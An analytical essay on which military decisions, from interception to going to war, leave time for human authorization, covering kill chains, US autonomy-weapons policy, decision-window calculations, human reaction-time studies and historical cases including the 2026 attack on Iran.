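# Which Military Decisions Need Machine-Speed Response, and Which Leave Time for Human Authorization

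## The chain of decisions behind a use of force

A military use of force, such as an air strike or the interception of a missile, comes at the end of a chain of decisions. People at different levels of a state and its armed forces make these decisions, and they have anywhere from months to seconds to do so. Many officers and defence writers now argue that war has become too fast for a person to approve each use of force. They argue that it requires machine speed, meaning that an action must be complete before a person could understand the situation and respond. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the decision in question.

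### Who decides what

The first decision is whether to fight. In most states, the head of state or government makes it, with the legislature's consent where the constitution requires it. A senior commander and planning staff then turn the political aim into a campaign plan that sets out what to achieve, in what order, and with which forces.

Choosing targets follows from the plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition from before its May 2026 revision, treats targeting as a command function. The commander has to take part, and no single branch is solely responsible for the work. Intelligence analysts, pilots, planners and military lawyers all contribute, and the results go into an air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft.

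A strike on a listed target needs separate approval, and the level of approval depends on the stakes. A commander close to the fighting often approves strikes on ordinary targets. Decisions on "sensitive targets", where the expected harm to civilians or the political fallout crosses a threshold set at national level, go higher up the chain of command.

Guiding the weapon to the target used to be a human job too, but it passed to machines while people went on choosing the targets, according to an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. A person had to aim rifles and unguided bombs, and someone still had to mark the target for laser-guided bombs. With satellite-guided weapons, the operator types in coordinates and the weapon guides itself to them.

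The defender's decision to intercept begins after the attacker's decision has ended, when a missile or drone is already in the air. The crew of a ship or an air-defence battery normally makes this decision. They may approve each shot or switch the system to a mode in which it fires by itself.

### The kill chain

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to checking the result of a strike. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

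Suppose a drone crew is searching for enemy artillery. They see something shaped like a howitzer under a net (find). They work out its coordinates and confirm that it is a working gun (fix). They keep the camera on it in case it moves (track). An officer picks a means of attack, such as a friendly battery within range (target). The battery fires (engage), and the drone crew looks again to see whether a second salvo is needed (assess). According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, the time from detection to opening fire could be 15 to 20 minutes or longer when people coordinated it by hand. This is usually called sensor-to-shooter time, though some sources count until impact.

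The decisions in this chain have different deadlines. The officer must determine whether the target is a gun or a decoy, and whether anyone is living in the farmhouse next to it, before the gun crew packs up and drives off. That deadline is an external clock, meaning one set by the enemy or by physics rather than by one's own plans. But the officer can consider the farmhouse while the battery is loading and aiming, so that question need not add any time. The officer can call off an artillery attack only until the battery fires, whereas the pilot of a small attack drone can turn it away until the last moments. If the first salvo wrecks the gun's wheels, the gun can't drive off, and the officer may have the next hour to decide whether to fire again. The decision that enemy artillery in this sector was worth attacking was probably made days before the drone took off.

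Military terms can obscure whether people have time to approve a strike. The U.S. Air Force divides targeting into deliberate, where there is time to put the target in a plan, and dynamic, where the target turns up too late for that. It warns against assuming that fixed targets are deliberate and mobile ones dynamic, because the planning cycle is flexible enough to cover most mobile targets. A "time-sensitive" strike can also be planned. In one of the Air Force's examples, ground commanders want a bridge destroyed at a particular hour to trap an enemy column. The timing matters a great deal, but people can approve the strike well beforehand. The approval becomes urgent only if the column moves faster than expected. The 2026 revision takes the same view, with the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) describing dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission.

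### How much the person does

Four terms cover most of what a person's role can be.

| Term | What the person does | Nearest category in US Directive 3000.09 | Common phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-engagement approval | Approves each strike or interception before it happens | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches while the system selects and engages, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop |
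| Full autonomy | Activates the system and takes no further part | Autonomous | Out of the loop |
| Pre-authorization | Approves a class of actions in advance, within limits of target, place and time | None | None |

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the official categories, which depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It can still perform other functions itself, such as finding and tracking candidates, ranking selected targets, timing the shot and homing in. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons in which an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

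The table's columns match only loosely. Per-engagement approval is stricter than the semi-autonomous category, in which an operator's single choice of a particular tank formation may lead to a dozen separate strikes. Pre-authorization differs from the other three because it describes when the person decides. A captain who clears the ship's defences to shoot down any incoming missile for the next six hours has pre-authorized those shots, whether or not a sailor then watches, ready to intervene. The directive has no name for this, although the Department of Defense requires weapons to finish their engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request operator input. The Department also says that a type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a "specific target group". A drone sent to attack any tank of that model in one valley therefore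 counts as autonomous, however carefully a commander drew the boundary.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does one or the other. Lawfare, a national security law site, found the belief in a ban widespread even inside the department. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), noted before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy. When the revision came out, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it prohibits no particular weapon. Autonomous weapons have to pass a senior review, with an exception for urgent defence of bases, ships and vehicles. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate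 response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

The directive does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has no agreed definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives Britain's formula as "appropriate human oversight".

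Just Security makes two good, more specific criticisms. First, the categories mix what a weapon can do with what its owners let it do. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can run an entire mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The same drone could therefore fit all three official categories. Second, the definition of a "specific target group" is unclear. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation.

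CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that people still read the definition as covering the drone or missile, while the choice of target increasingly happens in the software that commands many drones at once. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so some of this may change.

### Three reasons for automating

People who want machines to take over part of the chain argue that there is too little time, that there are too many targets, or that the radio link is gone. They often give these reasons together, but only the first is about speed.

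Time is short when outside events set a deadline that passes before a person can understand the situation. If a missile is seconds from a ship, having more officers on duty or training them better will not help.

A military with more targets than it can process is short of people, and would be even in a slow war. Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that his command left much of its intelligence unused because it had too few analysts. Small attack drones in Ukraine also require many people. CSIS counts three to six behind a single hit, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who makes the decision. With crews that size and hundreds of thousands of drones used each month, automation would obviously appeal to Ukraine even if every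 commander had plenty of time.

The 2026 war with Iran shows how easily a large number of strikes can be mistaken for a need to decide each one quickly. Schogol reports a sworn declaration in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that US forces had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages one target every 2.9 minutes, a pace that would be a problem only for one officer handling the targets one after another. Twenty officers working in parallel would have had nearly an hour for each. Some of the targets may well have been about to move and would have needed faster decisions, but we can't tell how many from the overall rate.

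Most drones need a continuous connection to an operator. According to CSIS, jamming, terrain, distance and the curve of the Earth can all cut it. A drone that has lost its link can't receive authorization, even if an hour of fuel and a stationary target leave the operator time to decide. One remedy is to select the target before the link is lost. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into), could pursue an already selected target after the connection dropped.

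These reasons can combine. In a saturation attack, so many weapons arrive at once that the defence doesn't have time to handle them one by one. But the reasons are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. A commander who is short of people can add staff or strike fewer targets per day. A commander who expects jamming can choose targets before launch, or have drones turn back when the link fails. When the time itself is too short, any human decision has to be made beforehand.

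### The dispute

An essay in The Cipher Brief argues against requiring human authorization. AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret a situation to almost nothing, but the whole decision cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. On this view, an enemy that lets machines decide will be faster by orders of magnitude, and a force that insists on full human control will lose before it can exercise that control. The essay also makes a second argument, which may be harder to answer.

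A reviewer who cannot check the machine's reasoning at the pace of the operation ends up approving it anyway, which adds delay without improving safety. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to take people out of the decision. He gave the example of a gun that fires automatically when a sensor detects movement, but offered no evidence of how far any of the four countries has progressed.

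Most lethal decisions are not urgent. Planners can schedule attacks on nearly all fixed targets and, according to Air Force doctrine, on most mobile ones. Where forces have sped up, they have mostly done so in the steps before approval. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence treats the time from detection to engagement as its main measure of effectiveness, but it still leaves the final decision to a human. AI helps there by spotting and sorting, which can save analysts up to 90% of their time on imagery. The US commander of the Iran campaign similarly said in March 2026 that AI had shortened work that used to take hours or days and that people still authorized the strikes, Defence Industry Europe reported. If analysis was taking up those hours, removing the human approver would save little time.

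Officials have reasons to give these assurances. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", but KTVZ reported that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions without explicitly limiting where AI may be used in the kill chain. The human role may also be changing, though the evidence is thinly sourced. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target* relays a Bloomberg report that unreleased US doctrine would have people monitor strikes that AI initiates.

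The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Cipher Brief limits its argument to "a specific class of decisions" and would leave most planning and intelligence work to people. The remaining dispute is over how large that class is, which a general comparison of human and machine tempo can't settle. A slower side loses only when its delay makes it miss a deadline it doesn't control. An enemy's fully automated kill chain doesn't shorten the time available to decide whether to strike its bridges, because the bridges stay where they are. But it may destroy a howitzer whose crew is still waiting for permission to fire, and in that kind of duel the enemy's speed does set the deadline. Telling the two situations apart requires working out the decision window for each decision, which is the time left for judgement after accounting for sensing, communication, launch and flight.

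## How to measure the time available for a human decision

The same five steps apply to a decision that takes months and to one that takes seconds.

1. Find the external clock.
2. Subtract the time that machines and physics use up, which leaves the decision window.
3. Compare the window with the time a person needs for this particular judgement.
4. If the window is too short, ask whether someone could make the judgement, or part of it, earlier.
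5. If there is time to spare, weigh the cost of using it against the errors it would prevent.

Steps 1 and 2 are mostly arithmetic. Step 3 is much less certain, because most of the evidence on how quickly people grasp a situation comes from drivers in simulators.

### The deadline and who set it

Finding the external clock requires asking what exactly would fail if the decision came a little later, and whether anyone on one's own side could change that. The moment a missile hits a ship is an external deadline, but a daily strike quota is not, because the headquarters that set the quota can lower it.

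Some deadlines depend partly on physics and partly on software settings. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulates a drone defence in which a human supervisor has to authorize each mission. The mission went ahead in every run when the supervisor took up to 10 seconds, and in none when the supervisor took 20. The camera could reconfirm the intruder for only about 8.5 seconds as it crossed the field of view, and some time later the software discarded the threat report as too old. The 8.5 seconds came from geometry, but the expiry time was a setting. A longer expiry time would have given the supervisor more time, at the risk of acting on stale information, and the paper recommends choosing it with the expected human decision time in mind. If a manufacturer says that its system leaves the operator 15 seconds, it is therefore worth asking how much of that limit is set by physics and how much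 by software.

### What machines and physics use up

Step 2 subtracts only the time taken by tasks that can't be done while the person is deciding. Suppose the howitzer in the earlier example will drive off ten minutes after the drone spots it. Relaying its position takes one minute, loading and aiming take three, and the shell flies for one. If the gun crew loads and aims while the officer decides, the officer has eight minutes to decide. If the crew waits for the decision before loading, the officer has five.

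For interceptions, the subtraction fits in one line:

W = (Rd − Rk)/vt − Rk/vi − ts

The decision window is W = (Rd − Rk)/vt − Rk/vi − ts, where Rd is the range at which the defender detects the threat, Rk is the range by which the defender must stop it, vt and vi are the speeds of the threat and the interceptor, and ts is the time for tracking and launch. The first term is the time the threat takes to fly from Rd to Rk, and the second is the time the interceptor takes to reach Rk. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) uses the same logic, with a reaction delay before the interceptor launches. The formula assumes constant speeds, a head-on approach and a single successful shot.

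The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from a ship's radar until the missile is quite close, so Rd is the distance to the radar horizon. *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs* (Smith, 2010) gives that distance in kilometres as 4.124 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. For an antenna at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, the distance is just under 28 km.

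Suppose the ship must stop the missile at least 3 km out, its interceptors average 0.9 km/s, and tracking and launch take 10 seconds. Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* assumes the same 10 seconds in its worked examples. A subsonic missile at 0.3 km/s takes about 82 seconds to get from the horizon to the 3 km line. Subtracting 3 seconds of interceptor flight and 10 of tracking and launch leaves about 69 seconds for a human decision. At 1 km/s, roughly three times the speed of sound, the missile covers the same distance in under 25 seconds, which leaves 11 seconds for the decision.

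| Detection | Missile speed | Window for one shot | Window if a second shot must remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar, just under 28 km | 0.3 km/s | 69 s | 51 s |
| Ship's radar, just under 28 km | 1 km/s | 11 s | None (17 s too short) |
| Airborne radar, 150 km | 0.3 km/s | 477 s | 459 s |
| Airborne radar, 150 km | 1 km/s | 134 s | 106 s |

The figures in the last column allow time for the crew to see whether the first interceptor has missed and to launch a second one 10 seconds later, the interval Smith assumes between shots. A ship relying on its own radar doesn't have time to do this against the fast missile, even if the crew takes no time to decide.

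These windows are about the right size. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a text on US Navy equipment, puts the time from detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it at less than a minute. Smith's figures for real missiles and a slightly lower radar mast imply about 79 seconds from horizon to impact for a French Exocet, and about 24 seconds for a version of the Russian Sunburn that flies at Mach 3.

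The time available depends much more on the radar's height than on the interceptor's speed. Doubling the interceptor's speed would add less than 2 seconds to either of the one-shot windows for the ship's own radar. Raising the antenna from 20 m to 80 m would extend the 11-second window to about 30 seconds, but Boord and Hoffman point out that ships have little scope for this. An airborne radar adds two minutes. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) argued that warships needed an elevated detection platform, though the aim was to allow more shots. Such a platform would add decision time even without longer-range interceptors, because the ship can still fire when the fast missile is about 6 km away.

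The 10 seconds for tracking and launch is a guess. If they take 20 seconds, the time left for a human decision against the fast missile drops from 11 seconds to about one.

Delays within a crew can also use up the available time before the person who decides learns of the threat. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The first took about two minutes to arrive, according to the timeline in War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. When the lookout later reported an incoming missile, nobody told the officer directing the ship's weapons, and the missile hit seconds later. Step 2 therefore has to include the time a crew takes to pass on reports, which is hard to predict from equipment specifications.

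### How long people need

Deciding whether to press a button takes much longer than pressing it. Research on automated cars has measured both times, because a car that reaches the limits of its software has to hand control back to a driver who may not have been watching the road.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, counted from the alert or hazard until they braked, steered or pressed a button. Averages for test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers given a 60-second countdown, so it mostly shows how long people take when there is no hurry.

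In the same pooled data, drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, and drivers who had already been through one take-over were a second faster the next time. In a few studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alert with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts cut take-over time by 64.7%. A trained sailor who is watching a screen and hears an alarm is probably near the fast end of the range.

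The average response time is a poor figure to design for, because many people take longer. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who were under no pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and Claims Journal (2017) reported that they warned against designing around typical times. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages tended to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so slow tasks are also the hardest to plan around. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models an operator's reaction time as a convex function of workload, so at high workloads each extra task adds more delay than the last.

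All of these figures measure how long people take to react, which can be less time than they need to understand the situation. A driver who takes the wheel after 2.7 seconds may not yet know what is in the next lane.

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured understanding by showing 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, with four or six other cars in each. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a view from above and marked whether each was moving faster or slower than their own. Their errors in the number and position of the cars shrank with longer clips and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds, but their errors about speed were still falling at 20 seconds. People could therefore tell where the cars were fairly soon but needed much longer to tell how they were moving, which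 is usually what a defender wants to know about a threat.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who got control back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard with drivers who had been in control throughout. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers who got control back needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as those who had kept it.

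The most informative data on judgement itself come from medicine. Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Oestmann in which radiologists looked for cancers on X-ray images. They found 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones in a quarter of a second, compared with 98% and 74% with unlimited time. The time limit therefore reduced detection by 28 percentage points for obvious cancers and 44 for subtle ones. If operators behave similarly, tests on clear-cut targets will make a short review look safer than it is.

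More time doesn't always improve overall accuracy, though. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people whose AI recommended an answer took 28.9 seconds on average to make a judgement, and those whose AI helped them examine hypotheses took 48.5. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But the group with recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than the control group did, while the slower group needed about as much as the control group. A force that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the extra 20 seconds were wasted, but they might matter quite a lot if "yes" meant firing.

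By these figures, an officer with an 11-second window has time to react, perhaps to take in a simple layout, and probably not to work out who is heading where. The officer could approve the shot in time without having judged much. The 69-second window leaves time for a real decision. The comparison with distracted drivers is rough. A naval crew that has watched the same stretch of sea for an hour already knows most of the situation, so the figures are too pessimistic for that crew. But nobody in the driving studies was trying to deceive the driver, as an enemy might. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US policy group ARI, draws on similar driving research to propose a five-second minimum review, which is less than the 7 to 12 seconds that Lu's participants needed for the layout alone.

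### Making the judgement earlier

When there is too little time for a human decision, it helps to split the decision into parts, because some can be settled in advance. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021), written by three US Air Force officers, divides any choice into four parts: listing the options, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result matters. It proposes giving the first three mainly to machines and keeping the fourth for people. Commanders can enter how much each result matters beforehand, and the system can then act at machine speed.

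In one example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without losing a jet then scores the same as sinking two carriers and losing two jets. If the commander strongly prefers one of those outcomes, the points need changing. This test is useful, but a commander can only run it when not under time pressure.

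A person can judge in advance how bad it would be to shoot down a friendly helicopter, but the evidence about whether a particular contact is one arrives late. Step 4 is therefore to identify which facts the judgement depends on and when they become available. If a sensor can reliably check the last fact to arrive, such as speed or height, a person can write the rule hours earlier. If only a person could recognize it, there is no good way to decide beforehand, and the commander has to either accept the machine's error rate or keep the system from firing by itself.

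Officers on some American warships already enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic engagement before any attack. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes the ship-defence system they use, for which reaction time is the critical constraint against the most advanced missiles. In its example scenario, adapted from a planning document, the officers set the rules earlier in the evening. When an aircraft launches missiles at their ships, they evaluate the first targets themselves, engage in semi-automatic mode, and switch to fully automatic for the last kills. The scenario is invented, so it is evidence of what the designers intended but not much evidence of how a tired crew would perform.

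### When waiting is worth it

A person who could decide now may also be able to look a little longer. Waiting makes sense when the expected harm from the errors it avoids exceeds the expected loss from the delay:

(e0 − e1) × H > L

Here e0 is the chance of a wrongful strike if the force acts now, e1 is the chance after waiting, H is the harm done by one wrongful strike, and L is the expected loss from the delay.

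Suppose a drone crew sees what looks like a truck-mounted rocket launcher. They think there is a 10% chance that it is a civilian truck. Two more minutes of watching would let them recognize six in ten civilian trucks, which would cut the chance of a wrongful strike to 4%. But a real launcher has a 20% chance of getting away in those two minutes. Waiting therefore avoids 0.06 wrongful strikes on average and loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 launchers. The crew should wait if a wrongful strike is more than three times as bad as letting a launcher go. If the launcher had a 50% chance of getting away, the threshold would be seven and a half times. (This assumes that a civilian truck would stay in view and that the longer look would never lead the crew to spare a real launcher.)

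The loss from delay can increase in steps. Against the subsonic missile in the table, a crew can take up to 51 seconds to decide and still fire two interceptors. Between 51 and 69 seconds, it has time for only one. If each interceptor had a 70% chance of hitting, independently of the other, losing the second shot would raise the missile's chance of getting through from 9% to 30%. After 69 seconds, the ship has only its close-range guns and decoys. A crew told to be quick, but not given these times, may fire in the first five seconds instead of using the time it has to check the contact.

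Waiting can also save ammunition. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) compares firing an interceptor from orbit immediately with allowing 30 seconds to decide. Firing immediately risks wasting a scarce interceptor on a missile that poses no serious threat, but waiting limits where an interceptor can still reach the missile.

Every number in the truck example is invented, and some would be much easier than others to replace with real ones. A force with enough drone video could count how long launchers stay put. Error rates are harder to measure, because a force that hits the wrong truck may never find out. Laboratory studies don't fill the gap. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) had participants look for targets from a virtual drone with the help of an AI cue that was either instant and 78% reliable or about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds late and 90% reliable. The study set both figures in order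 to examine trust, so they don't show how much reliability a real system would gain from the extra time. A commander also has to decide how many escaped launchers are as bad as one wrongful strike, preferably before the truck appears, because data can't settle that question.

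## Deciding to go to war under threat of surprise or decapitation

Governments usually take weeks or months to decide on war, but a surprise attack could take that time away. An enemy might destroy the forces a government needs, or attempt decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off a state's leaders so that they can't decide or give orders.

### The case for deciding fast

A ballistic missile fired from 1,000 km away takes about seven and a half minutes to reach a capital, and one fired from 500 km takes a little over five. (These times are calculated as √(2R/g), where R is the range and g is gravitational acceleration. The formula ignores the Earth's curvature and the engine's burn time.) Detecting the launch and finding the head of government, who may be asleep, takes up some of that time.

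Leaders may also die before they can decide anything. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, three strikes within a minute killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and some 40 senior figures, according to an Israeli military official in an Associated Press timeline (Newsday, 2026).

Striking first can also succeed. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force within about three hours, nearly all of it on the ground. If two enemies both believe that the first to strike will win, each has a reason to attack because the other might. But that belief is often mistaken. War on the Rocks gives the example of Germany, which attacked the Soviet Union in 1941 with a plan to destroy its army within a few months, and failed.

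Missile flight time sets the deadline for only a few decisions, such as taking shelter, firing interceptors and, for a state whose nuclear forces might not survive, retaliating. A government can wait until the missiles have landed to decide whether to fight a conventional war, provided someone with the authority to decide is still alive. To avoid the strike altogether by acting quickly, it has to attack before the enemy launches. It would base that decision on warnings, which have usually come much more than a few minutes before impact.

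### How much warning governments have had

July 1914 is probably the best example of military timetables cutting deliberation short. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum on 23 July, nearly four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Russia's generals wanted to mobilize early because their army took longer to assemble than Germany's. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German Kaiser, and approved it again the next afternoon. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilizing and declared war on the evening of 1 August.

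Russia's mobilization put Germany under time pressure but still left it days or weeks to act. Germany's own war plan left much less time. The army meant to defeat France before Russia was ready, so it had to enter Belgium almost as soon as it mobilized. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August to send the army east instead, his chief of staff told him that nobody could improvise such a deployment.

In 1967 Israel's government took about three weeks to decide to go to war. Egypt began moving troops into Sinai on 14 May and announced on the night of 22 May that it was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel's cabinet split evenly on war in late May and decided to wait. It voted for war on 4 June, and Israeli aircraft attacked at 7:45 the next morning. Waiting was risky and expensive, since many of the country's workers had been called up as reservists, but the attack still took Egypt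 by surprise.

Six years later, Israel had hours to decide whether to strike first. At about 4 a.m. on 6 October 1973, it received word from an Egyptian source that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, probably around sunset. Prime Minister Golda Meir met her ministers and generals at about 8 a.m. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for a pre-emptive air strike and full mobilization. By about 9:30 a.m. Meir had approved a large call-up but refused the strike, mainly because Israel would need American help and could not risk looking like the aggressor. Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m.

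Meir therefore had time to decide whether to strike first, but the call-up came too late for most of the reserves, who needed at least a day to reach the front. Deciding two days earlier would have helped much more than deciding an hour faster. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Meir on 25 September, and Israel knew that Egyptian forces were massing along the Suez Canal.

*Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) finds that intelligence services usually gave warning before Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars, but political leaders did not believe it. *The fallacy of unambiguous warning* cites similar findings on the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, where American leaders were pursuing policies that the warnings contradicted.

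Warnings look clearer after the attack has come. Israel raised its alert in the spring of 1973 for an attack that never happened, which gave officials some reason to doubt the next alarm. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also objects to sorting warnings simply into successes and failures. But a government doesn't have to be sure of an attack to disperse its aircraft or call up some reservists. Those steps can be costly, and an enemy may find them threatening, but they don't commit anyone to war.

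American officials began warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in early November 2021, more than three months before it happened. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. The invasion began before dawn on 24 February. Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air-defence units shortly beforehand but did not order general mobilization until the invasion had begun. Russian troops landed at an airfield near Kyiv on the first day, but the government survived.

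Officials who say that warning time has shrunk may also be talking about warning measured in years. Australia used to count on ten years' notice of a major conflict but now says it has lost that margin, according to The Forge, an Australian military website. The remedy is to build up forces sooner, which has little to do with how fast a cabinet can vote.

### The decision to attack Iran

The 2026 attack on Iran followed about two months of planning and ended in a rush over Khamenei's movements. The planning dates below come from Axios' *Two months, two tracks* and *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say*. The dates of the meetings and the flight come from New York Times reporting in The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) and *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026). The date of the order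 comes from the Pentagon briefing in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), and that of the briefing of Congress from a Reuters report by Banco, Slattery and Lubell, *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*.

| Washington time | Event | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | Trump and Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu discuss new strikes, tentatively for May | Two months |
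| 14 January | Trump nearly orders strikes, then orders a build-up instead | 45 days |
| 11 February | Netanyahu presents his case at the White House | 17 days |
| 21 February | The first planned date passes | 7 days |
| 24 February | Secretary of State Rubio briefs leaders of Congress | 4 days |
| 26 February, 5 p.m. | The last Situation Room meeting begins | 32 hours |
| 27 February, 3:38 p.m. | Trump gives the order | 9 h 37 min |
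| 27 February, about 11 p.m. | Israeli jets take off | 2 hours |
| 28 February, 1:15 a.m. | The attack begins, at 9:45 a.m. in Tehran | – |

Most of this comes from unnamed officials, and IsraelInfo's *«Сливы» о войне* ("Leaks about the war") notes that the published versions contradict each other in places.

Trump's advisers had time to examine the plan. American analysts divided it into four aims the night after Netanyahu presented it. They judged that killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's military could be achieved, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government could not. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that the war would drain American interceptor stocks and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Trump that killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government to power, according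 to a Wall Street Journal account in Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). By late August, Khamenei's son led the country, the Revolutionary Guard was attacking ships in the strait, and the war had no clear end.

The decision became urgent in the last two days before the attack. Banco and colleagues report that Trump had by then approved an operation in principle but had not set a date. Less than 48 hours before the attack, Netanyahu told him by phone that there might never be a better chance to kill Khamenei. New intelligence suggested that a meeting of Iran's leaders had moved from Saturday evening to Saturday morning. Three people briefed on the call believed that the call and the shrinking time left to act helped trigger the final order.

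Even then, the final meeting lasted about an hour and a half, and Caine told Trump that the order could wait until 4 p.m. the next day. Trump gave the order 22 minutes before that deadline. US forces spent the hours between the order and the attack loading weapons, rehearsing and moving two carrier groups towards their launch points.

Accounts conflict on whether the attack came early or late. It came a week after the first planned date, and officials disagreed about whether the main reason was bad weather or poor coordination. It is harder to establish whether the final change of timing delayed the attack or brought it forward. NDTV's *Why US, Israel Chose Saturday Morning For Strikes On Iran*, citing Reuters, reports that the attackers moved the strikes forward when the leaders' meeting moved. The New York Times reported only that they had planned to strike at night and switched to the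 morning, which Free Russia Forum's *NYT and WSJ* (2026) describes as a postponement. The switch was a delay if the strike had been planned for Friday night, but it brought the attack forward if the plan was for Saturday night. Saturday night seems more likely, because Reuters and the Washington Post both say that the meeting was originally due on Saturday evening, but neither gives the hour of the original strike.

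Either way, the attackers faced a deadline because their opportunity was about to expire. If Trump had let Saturday pass, Khamenei might have moved to a bunker, but Iran's missile factories would have stayed where they were. According to Newsday's timeline, administration officials told congressional staff the day after the attack that American intelligence had not suggested Iran was preparing to strike first. A defender whose enemy is about to launch faces a different deadline, because it will lose people and forces if it does nothing.

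The opportunity may not have been so rare either. Israeli officials told the Washington Post that they had watched Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the past year and that the group met almost every week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. Israel used AI to search intercepted data for clues to where leaders were. A state that can follow its enemy's leaders this closely will see many chances to strike that each look brief.

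The administration argued that Israel had set the deadline. Rubio told congressional leaders that Israel would probably attack whatever the United States did, and that Iran would then retaliate against American targets. But the United States was helping to plan the Israeli operation, so it presumably had some influence over the date. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, finds the argument hard to reconcile even with American governments' flexible definitions of an imminent threat.

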